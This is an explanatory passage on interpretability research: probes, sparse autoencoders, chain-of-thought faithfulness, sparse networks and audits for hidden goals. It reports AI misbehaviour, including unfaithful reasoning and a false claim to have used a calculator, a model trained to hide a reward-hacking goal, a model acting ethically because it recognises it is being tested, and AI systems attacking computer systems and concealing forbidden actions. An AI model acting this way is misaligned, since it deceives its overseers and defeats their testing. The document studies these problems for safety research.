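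The team used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models, training on 4,046 prompts and testing on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included harmful requests disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as repeating it in capital letters.

The linear probes detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on the new prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not separate even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a probe on the model's activity as rebuilt from the features, and it did worse on the new prompts than a probe trained on the original activity. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information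 about harmful intent.

The features did help the team find flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from simpler methods on that kind of task. The DeepMind team lowered the priority of fundamental work on sparse autoencoders. By December 2025, it had shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks to safety problems where it could measure its progress, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

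These results are stronger evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors than against using them for exploration. A linear probe can detect only what people have already labelled, and it offers no explanation. A hospital could train a probe on thousands of dangerous orders, but not on the fifth pharmacist's secret aims, because nobody would have any examples to label.

### Reasoning written in ordinary language

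The early rankings did not account for machines that write out their reasoning in plain English. Many language models now do this before they answer, in a passage called a chain of thought. The fifth pharmacist might write that the patient takes warfarin, that aspirin also slows clotting, and that it should ask the doctor. An inspector can read this without special tools.

Such reasoning is likely to be informative on hard problems. If a problem needs more sequential steps than a network like Llama can perform for one token, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so what it writes is part of the calculation.

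On easier problems, a language model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it got its answer. A logical system reasons with the same statements that an inspector reads, but a language model's explanation is text that it has learned to produce. Lindsey and colleagues examined examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed that it computed the square root of 64, as it had written. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph suggested that it was guessing.

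In the last case, the user asked for a calculation that involved multiplying the same cosine by 5 and said they had got 4 by hand. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. (The correct value, in radians, is about 0.755.) The written answer appeared to calculate forwards from the cosine to 4, but the model had worked backwards from 4. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one.

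These cases show that written reasoning can mislead, and that looking inside the model can sometimes expose the problem. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the prompts with a fair idea of what they would find.

A 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues argued that models' written reasoning offers a valuable opportunity for safety, but one that changes in training could easily spoil. For example, if developers penalised a model whenever it wrote about cheating, it might learn to cheat without writing about it.

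More capable models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The early rankings overlooked written reasoning as a useful source of transparency, but it may become less useful as models improve.

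### Training networks to be readable

Most interpretability researchers try to untangle finished networks, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train networks that were less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they built small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each update to the weights, the training program kept the largest ones in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily help represent many concepts.

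The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. To close the quotation, the model uses the first neuron to find where it opened and copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value produces a double mark, and a negative value a single one. This is about as easy to follow as the three rules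 of the hand-written pharmacist.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that this would go wrong in long lists, because the average falls as the text grows. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two of them give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.04 over 50, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives over ten. The model made the predicted mistake on longer lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Understanding the circuit let the researchers predict behaviour in cases that nobody had tested.

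Gao and colleagues picked three tasks to explain in full because the tasks looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable, similar to the trade-off between performance and readability that Nusser had reported for older methods. Larger models were both more capable and more readable, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are also so inefficient to train and run that the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. The researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, translating between the two at each layer so that people could use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one, but the results so far are preliminary.

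Later work examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these networks can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary network.

Bostrom had suggested a related plan, "motivational scaffolding", in *Superintelligence*. Developers would give an AI simple, temporary goals and keep its abilities below a dangerous level while encouraging it to form internal representations that people can read. They would then use those representations to write its final goals. For example, if an AI pharmacist had a readable concept of a patient's wellbeing, its developers could refer to that concept instead of defining wellbeing in code. Bostrom thought it was too early to tell how hard this would be.

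Gao and colleagues have shown that the first part is possible on a small scale, for concepts like quotation marks and brackets, but they did not try to write a goal in terms of those concepts. Their results also suggest a difficulty for Bostrom's plan, in which developers limit the AI's abilities for a while and then release it. A network that is readable because it is sparse may have to stay weak to remain so.

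### Translating activity into text

The newest tools are meant to put a model's internal activity directly into words. One is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Researchers average many of these tables to get one fixed formula for each layer, which turns the layer's activity into a list of words. For the sentence about Dallas, a good lens should show "Texas" somewhere in the middle layers.

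Some positions in a text add mostly noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into clusters and largely ignores the clusters that give poor results. It showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did, though they present this as an early result.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build a natural language autoencoder from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy writes a description of the model's activity. The second receives only this description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. If the activity encodes that a patient is elderly, leaving this out of the description will usually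 make the reconstruction worse, so the first copy learns to mention it.

The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models studied. They could reveal, for example, a user's occupation when the conversation only hinted at it. Reading them is far easier than sorting through 30 million features.

But the training does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, using odd phrases to mean things no reader would guess. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. These descriptions are a good source of hypotheses, but someone still has to confirm them.

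### Looking for hidden aims

Identifying what a model is trying to do is the hardest test of these tools. To make this easier to study, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal. Developers often train models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. Marks's team gave their model documents about a fictional study of reward models' biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model then exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its goal when asked.

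Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in this model for the biases described in the fictional study. They tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all 100 when they presented the text as a conversation with an AI assistant, but on only one when they presented the text alone. The biases seemed to have become part of the model's representation of the assistant character.

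The model's behaviour also changed when the researchers suppressed this feature and several related ones. One of the supposed biases, which the model had not been trained to exploit, was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In answers to a question about law schools, it reduced how often the model urged the user to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and how often it urged the user to vote from 56% to zero.

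By contrast, when a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup and the model answered "chocolate", the features for the biases contributed only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking contributed most of the effect, because the model had learned in training to mention chocolate in any recipe. Someone who saw only the answers would probably attribute the chocolate to the same hidden goal that mostly explains the poem, when it came mostly from a habit. This is a good argument for looking inside models, but it also shows how complicated an account of their goals may be.

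Lindsey and colleagues already knew what goal they were looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test in which AI agents had to investigate a misaligned model from start to finish. Agents that could read the text descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. But in both studies people had planted the fault, and a goal that emerged by accident might be vaguer or might not match any description an investigator would think of.

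Researchers have already used interpretability to correct misleading test results from models that nobody had deliberately misaligned. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues report that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be different. During the audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used natural language autoencoders to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

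Behavioural testing, however extensive, would not easily have shown this, because the model behaved exactly as the testers hoped. Ofria had met much the same problem with his digital organisms. Anthropic's researchers could partly get around it by examining the model's internal activity.

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team was now concentrating on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, together with broader studies of how models think. Part of the reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time.

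Explaining a network completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving more manageable. Anthropic already bases monitors for its models on such translation tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Investigators can follow up on an alarm, but they learn much less when a monitor detects nothing. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that finding nothing wrong with a model using their methods would be only modest evidence that it was safe.
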